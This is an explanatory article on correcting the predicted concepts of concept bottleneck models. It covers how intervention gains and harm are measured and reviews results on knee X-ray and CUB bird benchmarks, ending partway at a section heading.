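# Correcting the concepts of a concept bottleneck model: how much accuracy it recovers, and when it hurts

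## What it means to correct a concept, and how the gain is measured

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. It first predicts a list of named properties that people understand, called concepts, from an input. For a knee X-ray, these might include a bone spur or a narrowed joint. It then predicts the answer, such as how severe the arthritis is, normally using only the predicted concepts, which form the bottleneck. A radiologist can read and change these concepts. If the model has missed a bone spur, she can enter it and the model recomputes the grade.

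Predicting attributes before the final answer goes back at least to 2009, when researchers used the approach to recognise faces and identify animals. Neural networks that go straight from pixels to answer soon became more accurate than those systems. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks and made correcting concepts a main object of study. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) ranked the datasets used in 123 papers published since 2020. CUB, a collection of bird photographs, appears in 72 of the papers, celebrity faces in 21 and knee X-rays in only 6.

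Correcting a concept usually improves the model's prediction, sometimes a great deal, but in some models it makes the prediction worse even though every value entered is correct.

### The two parts and three ways to train them

The concept encoder, g, turns an input x into predictions ĉ = g(x), one for each of k concepts. The label predictor, f, turns those into the answer ŷ = f(ĉ). Training needs examples that carry the input x, the true concepts c and the true label y. It also needs two loss functions, which measure how wrong a prediction is: L_C for the concepts (summed over all k of them) and L_Y for the label. Koh and colleagues compared three regimes, each of which minimises a sum over the training examples:

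- **Independent training** fits the two parts separately. The encoder minimises L_C(g(x), c). The label predictor minimises L_Y(f(c), y), with the true concepts as its input.
- **Sequential training** fits the encoder in the same way and then leaves it alone. The label predictor minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so its input is the finished encoder's predictions, mistakes included.
- **Joint training** fits both parts at once, by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c).

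The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to label accuracy when the joint model is trained. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes a standard network that isn't trained to predict concepts, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. If λ is too small, training does little to tie the number labelled "bone spur" to actual bone spurs, so replacing that number with the true value may not help the label predictor much.

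Independent training fits the label predictor to true concepts, which are what a correction supplies. The other two regimes fit it to predicted concepts, so a corrected concept differs slightly from the inputs it was trained on.

### What passes through the bottleneck

The label predictor receives *soft* concept predictions as probabilities or raw scores, such as 0.83 for "black wing". *Hard* concept predictions are first rounded to 0 or 1, usually with a threshold of 0.5.

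Soft values allow *leakage*, which is information in a concept's representation beyond what the concept's true value carries. Two species may both have black wings, but the encoder may give one 0.83 and the other 0.97, and the label predictor can use that difference to tell them apart. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, expresses this using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks about the task when its representation reveals more about the label than its true value does.

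A concept set is *incomplete* when some uncertainty about the label remains even after all the concepts are known. For example, a list of attributes that omits scales isn't enough to identify reptiles reliably. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) writes this condition as H(Y | C) > 0.

One common remedy is a *residual channel*, a set of extra unlabelled values that the label predictor receives along with the concepts. A CBM with such a channel is called a Hybrid CBM. It can be more accurate, but Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the channel may also carry information about the concept the user wants to change.

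Concept labels can be *image-level*, recorded separately for each picture, or *class-level*, the same for every picture of a class. Koh and colleagues produced class-level labels for the birds by majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. They kept image-level labels for the knee X-rays.

### Carrying out a correction

An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept value at test time with a value from outside the model. A *correction* is an intervention that uses the value recorded as true in the dataset. It changes a number inside the model, not the patient's condition. The concept also doesn't have to cause the label. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling can help predict arthritis without causing it, so correcting a wrong value for swelling can still improve the predicted arthritis grade.

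When the label predictor works on the concept's value itself, correcting a concept means replacing the predicted value ĉ_j with the true value c_j and running f again. The other predictions, and the residual channel if there is one, stay the same. Koh and colleagues did this on the knee data, where each concept is a grade.

In the sequential and joint bird models, the label predictor receives each concept's logit, the raw score before the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−s) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. No finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1, so there is no true value to copy in. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 95th percentile of the concept's logits over the training data if the concept was present, and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. If the 95th percentile for "black wing" were 4, correcting the concept to "present" would set its logit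 to 4, a probability of about 0.98. Koh and colleagues concede that the choice of percentile is arbitrary, and they suspected that it reduced the benefit of correction for their models.

These experiments rarely involve real experts. Instead, they use an *oracle*, a procedure that looks up the recorded value of any concept. This makes the results optimistic, because an oracle avoids the mistakes people make when they are tired or misread an image. Its answers are also only as accurate as the records, and Skirzyński and colleagues found annotator errors or uncertainty in the concept labels of six of the ten most used datasets.

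### A worked example, and a curve

Take an invented model that decides whether a knee has severe arthritis from three soft concepts: bone spur, narrowed joint and hardened bone. Its label predictor is linear:

s = 2 × spur + 2 × narrowing + 1 × hardening − 2.5

The model predicts "severe" if s is above zero, and the sigmoid of s is its probability of "severe". With true concepts, it predicts "severe" exactly when at least two of the three signs are present. We assume this rule also gives the right answer, so the concept set is complete.

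Knee A is severe, with a spur and a narrowed joint but no hardening. The encoder misses the spur, predicting 0.1 for spur, 0.9 for narrowing and 0.1 for hardening. The score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 0.1 − 2.5 = −0.4, which gives a probability of 0.40, so the model wrongly predicts "not severe". When the oracle corrects the spur value to 1, the score becomes 2 + 1.8 + 0.1 − 2.5 = 1.4, the probability rises to 0.80, and the model correctly predicts "severe".

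The example has three more knees, B, C and D. B has only a narrowed joint, and the encoder predicts 0.25, 0.9 and 0.9. C has a spur and hardening, and the encoder predicts 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. D has only a spur, and the encoder predicts 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the same as for knee A, but two of these predictions are wrong for D. The table shows each knee's score as the oracle corrects the spur, then the spur and the narrowing, then all three concepts. The last three rows are averages over the four knees.

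| | No correction | Spur | Spur, narrowing | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (severe) | −0.4, wrong | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| B (not severe) | 0.7, wrong | 0.2, wrong | 0.4, wrong | −0.5 |
| C (severe) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D (not severe) | −0.4 | 1.4, wrong | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Task error | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Squared error | 0.287 | 0.282 | 0.182 | 0.115 |
| Log loss | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.541 | 0.406 |

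Plotting the task-error row (50, 50, 25, 0) against the number of corrected concepts gives an *intervention curve*. This is the standard way to report results in the field, sometimes with accuracy in place of error. Espinosa Zarlenga also compares models by the area under the accuracy curve.

This curve starts flat because correcting the spur fixed the prediction for knee A but made the one for knee D wrong. The model had made two mistakes on D, by missing a spur and by detecting a narrowing that wasn't there. Those two concepts carry the same weight, so the mistakes cancelled out until the spur was corrected.

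The order of correction also matters. If the oracle had corrected hardening first and then the spur, the same four knees would have given 50, 25, 25, 0. So two curves are comparable only if the experimenters chose the concepts in the same way. Koh and colleagues used one fixed order for all knees, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on held-out data, and a random order for the birds. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) tested more sophisticated rules, such as first correcting the concept whose probability is nearest to 0.5.

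The unit on the horizontal axis also varies. Some experiments correct one yes-or-no concept at a time. Others correct a group of related concepts together, assuming that a person who can see the wing will name its colour and so settle "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing-colour concept. Correcting ten groups can therefore mean correcting many more than ten concepts.

### Intervention harm

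Verghese and colleagues give the damage a formal definition. Let R_S be the risk, that is the expected task loss, after correcting the concepts in a set S, and let R_∅ be the risk with no correction. The *intervention harm* of S is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

A positive value means that true corrections made the predictions worse on average. This is called *endpoint* harm when S contains all the concepts and *partial* harm when it contains only some. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) had earlier defined nearly the same quantity with the opposite sign. They called it intervenability, the loss before an intervention minus the loss after, averaged over the interventions a user might make.

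The definition doesn't specify a loss, and whether a correction counts as helpful, neutral or harmful can depend on which loss is used. In the invented example, correcting the spur alone leaves the task error unchanged, lowers the squared error by 0.005 and raises the log loss by 0.007.

The results differ because each measure treats confidence differently. Task error, which is 100% minus accuracy, changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Squared error is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the truth, so one image can contribute at most 1. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, measured in nats, and has no upper limit. The prediction for knee D ended up confidently wrong. Its log loss rose by 1.11, more than the combined fall of 1.08 on the other three knees, while its squared error rose by 0.48, slightly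 less than their combined fall of 0.50.

The measures can disagree by much more than this. In one of their proofs, Verghese and colleagues construct a model that outputs a number and is wrong on a fraction p of cases both before and after the correction. Each wrong answer is off by 1 before the correction and by b after it, where b can be arbitrarily large. With p = 10% and b = 3, the share of wrong answers stays at 10% while the mean squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

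This also happens with real data. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared two training objectives on the bird data. The one designed to reduce harm changed accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, but it had the higher log loss for all 80 concept sets tested. Which measure matters more depends on the use. Accuracy is probably enough for someone who only wants the name of the bird, but a doctor who reads a predicted probability of cancer should care about log loss.

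Large effects in opposite directions can also offset each other in an average, as they did with knees A and D. Lai and colleagues therefore add up the rises and the falls in loss separately. They also criticize η for comparing a model with its own uncorrected predictions. If two models both reach a log loss of 0.40 after correction, one from 0.45 and the other from 0.55, the second has the better η (−0.15 against −0.05) only because it started out worse.

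A large gain from corrections can also be misleading, because forcing everything through a bottleneck may have lowered the model's accuracy in the first place. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore report the corrected model's accuracy minus each of two baselines, its own accuracy before correction and the accuracy of a standard network with no concepts. A CBM can gain a lot from correction and still be less accurate than the standard network.

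## Knee X-rays: large gains from two corrections, and a first case of harm

Koh and colleagues (2020) tested correction on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Correcting two of the ten concepts roughly halved the squared error of the predicted severity. In one model, trained with very little weight on the concepts, entering the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse.

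### What the radiologists recorded

The dataset has 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients. Each data point is one knee at one of five yearly visits. Koh and colleagues split the data by patient, so the 11,320 test X-rays came from 1,295 people who had no X-rays in the training set.

The label is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard severity scale from 0 to 4. In the definitions that Ko et al. (2025) reproduce, grade 2 means definite bone spurs and possibly a narrowed joint space. Grade 3 requires definite narrowing and some hardening of the bone, and grade 4 means large spurs, marked narrowing and severe hardening.

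Radiologists had also graded 18 features of the knees. Koh and colleagues dropped eight, such as cysts, because at least 95% of the training X-rays didn't show them and including them made the predicted severity less accurate. The other ten became the concepts. Two are narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the joint, and eight are spurs and hardening, each graded on both sides of the thigh bone and the shin bone.

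The records have a large gap because the Initiative's readers graded spurs and hardening only in patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis in assuming that all other patients had neither sign, and entered zeros for them. With those zeros, the concepts can't separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades, which left a four-level label from 0 to 3.

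The concept encoder was a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, already trained on everyday photographs. The label predictor was a small neural network with three layers. Both did regression, outputting numbers on a continuous scale, so a knee could get a predicted severity of 1.7. Training minimised the squared error.

### The gain from two corrections

Koh and colleagues measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, in grades. Before any correction, the RMSE was 0.435 for the independent model and 0.418 for both the sequential and the joint model. A standard network with the same layers but no training on concepts had an RMSE of 0.441, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task. The sequential model matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the training data.

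Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case, in which every relationship is linear, to see when a bottleneck might help in this way. They compared the excess error, meaning the error above the lowest achievable level, of an independent CBM and of a direct regression. As the number of training examples grows without limit, the ratio of the two is at most

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and σ_C² a quarter of σ_Y², the bound is 0.21. A bottleneck is therefore most useful when the concepts are few and less noisy than the label.

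Koh and colleagues ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one alone helped on the validation data. Correcting the top two lowered the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3, or from about 0.17 to 0.09 in squared error.

The ranking ignores overlap between concepts. If two concepts carry mostly the same information, both can rank high even though correcting the second adds little once the first is right. With a better ranking, two corrections might therefore have helped more.

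Koh and colleagues don't name the two concepts, but narrowing is a likely candidate. In *Knee-xRAI*, Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026) built a grading system on 8,260 X-rays from the same Initiative. It measures narrowing, spurs and hardening separately, and also uses the image directly. When they replaced the narrowing measurements with zeros, the share of knees graded correctly fell from 88% to 0% for grade 4 and from 76% to 19% for grade 3. Zeroing the spur or hardening measurements barely changed the system's agreement with the recorded grades. This may be partly because the system measured spurs and hardening poorly, which would make those measurements less useful for predicting the grade.

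### Why the independent model starts worse and ends best

With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model had a lower error than the sequential and joint models, although its error had started slightly higher. Koh and colleagues attribute this to what each label predictor learned from.

The independent label predictor was trained on true concept values, so each correction replaces one of the encoder's predictions with the kind of input it was trained on. The sequential and joint label predictors were trained on the encoder's predictions and adapted to its mistakes, so a corrected value is unlike their training inputs. Corrections still help, because a true value is more informative than a predicted one, but these label predictors can't make full use of it.

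As an invented example, suppose that narrowing is the only concept, with grades 0, 1 and 2, and that the label is 1 for knees with grade 2 and 0 for all others. There are five knees. Two have clear X-rays, and the encoder correctly predicts grade 0 for one and grade 2 for the other. The other three have true grades of 0, 1 and 2, but their X-rays are hazy and the encoder can't tell them apart. Because it was trained on squared error, it predicts their average grade, 1, for all three.

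The independent label predictor has learned the true rule that a narrowing of 1 means a label of 0. It outputs 0 for all three hazy knees and is wrong about the one with grade 2. The sequential label predictor has learned that one in three knees with a predicted narrowing of 1 has the label 1, so it outputs 1/3, which is the best available prediction. Over the five knees, the sequential model's mean squared error is 0.13, against 0.20 for the independent model.

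An oracle then corrects all the narrowing values. The independent model makes no errors, and the sequential model's error is 0.02. The sequential model still outputs 1/3 for the knee whose true grade is 1, because it learned to treat that number as a sign of a hazy X-ray.

In the real experiment, the gap in starting error was only 0.017, which is less than the independent model's variation between training runs (±0.024, two standard deviations). But the gap is in the direction we would expect from the mismatch, and *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives the same reason for why independent training tends to perform worse without corrections. A worse start can also make the gain from correction look larger than it should, as Lai and colleagues warned. This can't fully explain the independent model's gain on the knee X-rays, because that model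 also finished with the lowest error.

The best training regime therefore depends on how many concepts the user will correct. Independent training is the better choice for someone who will correct all ten, while sequential or joint training may do slightly better for someone who will rarely correct any.

### The control model: true values, larger error

Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, as a control. When they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, its test error rose slightly. This is intervention harm, and the cause has to be in the model because every value entered was the recorded one.

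With such a low λ, wrong concepts add little to the training loss. Koh and colleagues had rescaled each concept to have a standard deviation of 1, so an error of one standard deviation in the encoder's value for inner narrowing adds 1 to the loss when λ = 1, but only 0.01 when λ = 0.01. The main joint model's average squared error on the severity grade was about 0.17. On a typical knee, then, no improvement in the grade could offset such a large concept error at λ = 1, but a small improvement could at λ = 0.01.

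The encoder of the control model was therefore freer to use the ten numbers for anything that helped predict the grade, and Koh and colleagues found that these numbers were less well aligned with the true concepts. Suppose the number labelled "inner narrowing" equals half the true narrowing plus some other information about severity, and the label predictor doubles it to compensate. For a knee with a true narrowing of 2, the encoder might output 1.1, which the label predictor turns into 2.2. If a radiologist enters the true value of 2, the label predictor turns it into 4. Her value is correct, but it is on a different scale from the encoder's output. Her correction also erases the extra information about severity, whose presence in that number is a form of leakage.

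The control had a low label error before correction, so a developer who looked only at that error would have had no warning. Checking how well the encoder predicts the concepts on held-out data would help, but Koh and colleagues conclude that even label accuracy and concept accuracy together don't determine how well a model will respond to correction. Their clearest evidence comes from changing the label predictor.

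### Why a linear label predictor gained less

Corrections became less effective when Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network with a single linear layer, which multiplies each concept by a weight and adds up the results. Before correction, the linear and non-linear models had similar errors. In independent and sequential training, the encoder doesn't depend on the label predictor, so the concept predictions were equally good. Koh and colleagues called this result surprising but didn't explain it.

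The obvious explanation is that severity isn't a linear function of the concepts. The independent models are a strong test of this, because once all ten concepts are corrected, the encoder no longer affects the prediction, and the label predictor receives the kind of values it was trained on. If the linear label predictor still does worse at that point, it must be because a weighted sum fits the grades less well. Koh and colleagues report that the choice of label predictor had a large effect on the independent models.

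The way radiologists assign the grade also fits this explanation. A reading protocol from a similar project, the Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study, assigns grades largely by thresholds. A knee with a definite spur but no narrowing gets a code of 1.9, and any narrowing raises it to 2. Grade 3 usually means a narrowing score above 1, and grade 4 usually means the maximum of 3. The scale also stops at 4, while a weighted sum keeps rising as a knee shows more signs.

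The departure from linearity may be small, though. Among knees with spurs, the protocol's severity grade usually rises by one for each extra grade of narrowing, and a straight line can fit that well. So it isn't obvious why the linear model matches the neural network before correction but falls behind afterwards.

The five invented knees suggest a reason. The best straight line through them is 0.5 × narrowing − 0.1, whether fitted to the true or the predicted values. The table compares this line with the two label predictors that can learn any rule.

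| Label predictor | Output for narrowing of 0, 1, 2 | Squared error before correction | Squared error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible, independent | 0, 0, 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Flexible, sequential | 0, 0.33, 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Linear, either regime | −0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Before correction, the line does almost as well as the flexible sequential predictor. The encoder's uncertainty blurs the sharp step between grades 1 and 2 into a gradual rise, which a line can approximate. Corrections restore the step, which a line can't fit. The same effect on the real knees would explain why the linear and non-linear models perform alike before correction but not after, though the 2020 experiment doesn't test this directly.

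*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) later supports the same conclusion with two other tasks that a linear layer can't solve even with a perfect encoder. One is to recognise images that contain either an orange square or a blue circle but not both. The effect of each shape on the answer depends on whether the other is present, so no pair of weights works. A linear layer could solve the task if it also received one concept for a square without the circle and another for the reverse, so the failure comes from combining the original concepts with a linear label predictor.

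*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) compared how several forms of label predictor respond to correction. One version searches for a formula that links the concepts to the label. On regression tasks, its error fell to nearly zero as the share of corrected concepts approached 100%, because the formulas it found were close to the true ones. On classification tasks, a mixture of linear predictors responded best among the models whose rules a person can read, probably because the true relationship there was closer to linear. The benefit of correction seems to depend on whether the label predictor has the same form as the real relationship, and a linear predictor probably doesn't for the knee X-rays.

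### A later curve on the same data

Few later studies have used these X-rays. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) used them to examine which concept to request next. It treated the four severity levels as separate classes and measured accuracy, so its curve isn't directly comparable with the RMSE curve from 2020.

The CooP method chooses which concept to correct next for each X-ray separately. It scores every uncorrected concept and picks the one with the highest score. The score rises with the encoder's uncertainty about the concept and with how much the concept's true value is expected to change the probability of the currently predicted grade. It falls with the cost of asking for that value.

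For the knees, a fixed order beat a random one, and CooP beat the fixed order. A more complex method, which uses reinforcement learning to choose what to ask for at each step, did slightly better than CooP after the first few questions. The size of CooP's advantage is unclear because the abstract gives accuracy gains of 5–10% from five questions across the knee, bird and chest X-ray datasets, while the results section gives 20–25%.

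Chauhan and colleagues also ran an oracle that uses the right answer to pick whichever concept helps most at each step. Accuracy still fell after some true concepts were added, though they don't tie this to a particular dataset. They attribute the drops to the oracle's step-by-step search and the small number of training examples for certain rare concepts. Such an oracle also has to pick a concept at every step, so late in the curve only harmful corrections may be left.

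### What this says about doctors

Koh and colleagues thought their results hinted that a radiologist working with a CBM might outperform either alone. Networks similar to theirs agree with the consensus grade about as well as an individual radiologist does, and the concept values that improved the predictions came mostly from a single radiologist. The Initiative used one reader for spurs and hardening, which make up eight of the ten concepts. Two readers graded the narrowing and the overall severity, and a further procedure settled some of their disagreements.

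No radiologist used the model, however, and Koh and colleagues say that showing a real benefit would take careful human studies. The corrections came from the same readings as the severity grade the model predicts. Radiologists rely on spurs, narrowing and hardening when they assign that grade, so the recorded concepts may fit it better than another doctor's readings would. The Initiative's readers also compared X-rays from different visits, while the model sees only one X-ray.

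Disagreement between doctors matters here because a difference of one grade can change a patient's treatment, for example from conservative therapy to an injection into the joint (Irfan et al.). Ko et al. note that the original scale describes the structural changes so loosely that different studies have adopted different rules. Skirzyński et al. couldn't check how noisy the Initiative's concept labels are.

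Koh and colleagues filled in zeros for patients whom nobody had assessed for features such as bone spurs. Only patients who never reached severity grade 2 went unassessed, so all of their knees belong to the lowest severity level. When the oracle "corrects" a bone spur in one of these patients, it enters a zero that follows from the severity grades. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from information about the label that a doctor reading the X-ray wouldn't supply. An intervention curve for only the patients whose spurs and hardening the readers had graded would show how much this matters.

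## Bird species: what correction achieves when every species has one set of labels

In the knee data, each X-ray has its own concept grades, but in CUB, the field's most used benchmark, all photographs of a bird species usually share the same concept labels. Correcting every concept can then reduce the error to zero, largely because the labels together identify the species. Correcting only some concepts helps less, and a few models gain nothing or get worse.

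### How the species labels came about

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and 5,794 of the photographs are in the test set. For each photograph, one crowdworker answered 312 yes-or-no questions about attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and recorded how certain they were of each answer or that the part wasn't visible. The workers weren't bird experts, and their answers are noisy. Koh and colleagues mention bellies that some workers called red and others rufous, a reddish brown.

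Because of this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, then dropped every attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote. This left 112 concepts, which form 28 groups based on how their names begin. All the back patterns, for example, are one group. When the oracle corrects a group, it sets every concept in that group to the species' value.

The vote also removes real variation, for example between males and females or between young and adult birds. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species labels with the original answers for each photograph and found that they agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers were most certain of raised agreement to just 84%, so hesitant answers explain little of the gap. Some of the gap comes from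 hidden parts, because the species label gives, for example, a leg colour even when the legs are out of view.

### Why full correction can reach zero error

Saralajew and colleagues point out that each species has its own combination of the 112 values. A full set of corrections therefore works like a key in a lookup table, and a linear label predictor is enough to read it. Let c_j be the value entered for concept j, and let s_j be the label of species s for that concept. The number of mismatches between the entered values and species s is

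d(c, s) = Σ_j (c_j + s_j − 2·c_j·s_j)

For a given species, every s_j is constant, so d(c, s) is a weighted sum of the entered values plus a constant. A linear layer can therefore give each species the score −d(c, s). After full correction, the true species has no mismatches and every other species has at least one, so the true species scores highest.

A trained layer may not learn these exact weights. But when the label predictor is trained independently, its training data contains only 200 different inputs, and full correction always produces one of them. Shin and colleagues found that correcting every concept reduced the error to 0%.

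A birdwatcher describing what is in the photograph might not achieve the same accuracy. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the crowdworkers' answers for each photograph, the best one identified only 37.5% of the test birds. A careful expert's answers would probably give better results, since the crowdworkers made mistakes, but the gap to 100% is very large.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a model that classifies a written description of the photograph. Adding the top-ranked concept for the true species to the description raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5% on the 20 species with the most errors. A user would have to know the species already to choose that concept, so the result shows how much knowing the species can help.

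Majority voting can even make a truthful correction harmful. Most photographs of black terns in CUB show black underparts, but some show white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the model tends to identify the white-bellied birds correctly only when the underparts concept is set to "black". The oracle would enter the majority label, "black", but a user who entered the white she sees could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

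### The first curves, and the trouble with raw scores

Koh and colleagues trained their bird models with a larger image network than for the knees, and with a single linear layer as the label predictor. This time the bottleneck made the models less accurate before correction:

| Model | Error before correction | Effect of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | has no concepts to correct |
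| Independent | 24.0% | largest gain |
| Sequential | 24.3% | smaller gain |
| Joint, raw scores | 19.9% | no gain |
| Joint, probabilities | 22.4% | gain |

Koh and colleagues corrected the groups in random order, and the error fell substantially only after they had corrected several. Many of these corrections were probably irrelevant to identifying the bird. Suppose the model gives similar scores to two species that differ in only two of the 28 groups. Five groups picked at random include at least one of those two only about a third of the time.

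Before correction, the joint model was the most accurate of the three main CBMs, but corrections didn't improve it. To test whether their percentile rule for raw scores (the 95th for "present", the 5th for "absent") was the reason, Koh and colleagues trained a second joint model with the same λ. Its label predictor received probabilities instead of raw scores, so the oracle could enter 0 or 1. Corrections worked better on this model, but its error before correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the first.

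An invented example shows how the raw scores could cause the problem. Species A and B both have hooked beaks, but the joint encoder gives "hooked beak" a score of 3 for A and 7 for B, and the label predictor can use this difference to tell them apart. If the 95th percentile is 7, correcting the concept to "present" raises A's score to 7 and makes A look like B, even though the encoder had already detected the hooked beak. As probabilities, the two scores are 0.95 and 0.999, both close to the corrected value of 1. The narrower range also makes it harder for the encoder to pass on extra information about the species, which may partly explain the higher starting error. Koh and colleagues suspected that the sigmoid makes training harder.

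The percentile rule has another weakness with rare concepts. The rarest belong to 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. If the encoder ranks the photographs well, the 95th percentile of such a concept's scores lies at the border between birds that have it and birds that don't. The oracle therefore enters a borderline score for "present", while for "absent" it enters the 5th percentile of the training scores.

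Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the rule can't be sound, because no single score means "present" if the score also carries other information. They add a term to the training loss that draws each score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A correction can then set the score to 3 or −3, which are close to the values the label predictor was trained on.

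They tested this on CUB with the concepts from twelve randomly chosen groups. Their ordinary CBM was 77.6% accurate before correction, and they report that such models can become less accurate when users correct many concepts. With a weak or medium weight on the new term, the models started at 78.3% and 77.4% and responded best to corrections. A strong weight lowered the starting accuracy to 73.5%. So raw scores can be made safe to correct with little or no loss of starting accuracy.

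### How many corrections a user has to make

Shin and colleagues repeated the comparison of training regimes in 2023, and independent training again gained the most from corrections.

The order of correction made a large difference. When Shin and colleagues corrected single concepts at random, they needed 43 of the 112 to halve the error, but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose probabilities were nearest to 0.5. When they corrected whole groups, they needed 11 of the 28 in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty. The advantage is smaller for groups, possibly because averaging the uncertainty over a group hides the one doubtful concept in it. Computing the uncertainty takes little time compared with correction by a person, since they estimate that the encoder takes about 0.02 seconds per image and a crowdworker about 0.7 seconds per concept.

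*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reported that a CBM needs about 13 corrections per image to go from 68% to 90% accuracy. Each correction covers a whole group, so a user would have to correct nearly half of the 28 groups for each image, even when starting with the most uncertain ones.

With all groups corrected, accuracy was 93.9% rather than 100%, probably because this was a sequential model, whose label predictor had learned from predicted concepts. Singhi and colleagues also measured the area under the accuracy curve, for which a model that was always right would score about 2,800. The independent model scored 2,653, the joint model 2,580 and the sequential model 2,461, so jointly trained models don't always respond worst to correction.

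An ordinary CBM needs so many corrections partly because it treats each one in isolation. If a user marks the wing as white, the prediction for a white belly doesn't change, although the two often occur together. Singhi and colleagues added a small network that updates the remaining concepts after each correction without changing the user's entries. With this network, the model reached its final accuracy after about 16 corrections instead of 24.

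### Results from 2026

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, does this updating with exact probabilities. The model assumes that each photograph belongs to one of K unnamed classes, each with its own typical combination of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. It first estimates a weight π_k for each class from the image. When a user enters some concept values, the weights change by Bayes' rule:

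new π_k = π_k·L_k / Σ_l π_l·L_l

Here L_k is the probability of the entered values in class k. In an invented example with two classes, dark birds have a weight of 0.4 and pale birds have a weight of 0.6. A black crown and a black throat each have probability 0.9 for a dark bird and 0.1 for a pale bird. Before correction, the probability of a black throat is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. If the user enters a black crown, the weight of the dark class rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06) = 0.86, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.79.

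Before correction, Park's model identified 72.4% of the birds, compared with 67.5% for an ordinary soft CBM and 67.3% for a hard one. Of the models tested, it also gained the most from corrections.

This may work so well on CUB partly because each species has one set of concept labels, so there are at most 200 combinations. The log loss for predicting all of an image's concepts together fell from 16.5 with the soft CBM to 1.2 with Park's model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, it fell only from 49 to 33. Where concepts vary more within a class, one correction should give less information about the others.

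In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) corrected groups of concepts in random order and found that soft joint models lost accuracy partway through. Their plain model was 70.8% accurate before any correction, but its accuracy averaged only 54.4% over the whole correction curve. They attribute the dip to leakage, which makes the model unstable when only some of the concepts have been corrected.

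They also trained versions with a penalty on how much the concept values reveal about the image. One of these averaged 65.6%, which is much better but still below its starting accuracy of 72.7%. That is hard to reconcile with their description of its curve as rising steadily, since a rising curve can't average less than its starting value. The comparison between the two averages is probably more reliable than either number alone.

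Correction can also cause many new mistakes even when it raises average accuracy. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the correction raises the scores of all concepts labelled as present and leaves the others unchanged. This increased accuracy on CUB from 76.5% to 83.2%. It fixed 61% of the errors but made 9.9% of the previously correct predictions wrong. On a test set of this size, that means about 830 birds were newly classified correctly and about 440 were newly misclassified. The gain depended on the labels, since raising the same number of scores according to shuffled labels lowered accuracy to 53.5%.

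*SL-CBM* (2026) tested corrections of 0 to 110 concepts. Only one model benefited, and its training had encouraged it to find each concept in the right part of the image. Two others, PCBM and CSS, became less accurate. The paper's explanation is that correction can do harm when a model hasn't learned the concepts faithfully.

Saralajew and colleagues describe how this could happen, although they didn't test corrections. An encoder can predict "curved beak" from signs of the species elsewhere in the photograph. An encoder that relied only on what is visible would agree with the species labels about 82% of the time, while Park's models reach 95–96%. The label predictor then learns to treat the "curved beak" score as general evidence about the species. A user who looks at the beak and changes the score supplies a different kind of information from what the label predictor learned to use.

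### Hidden parts entered as absent

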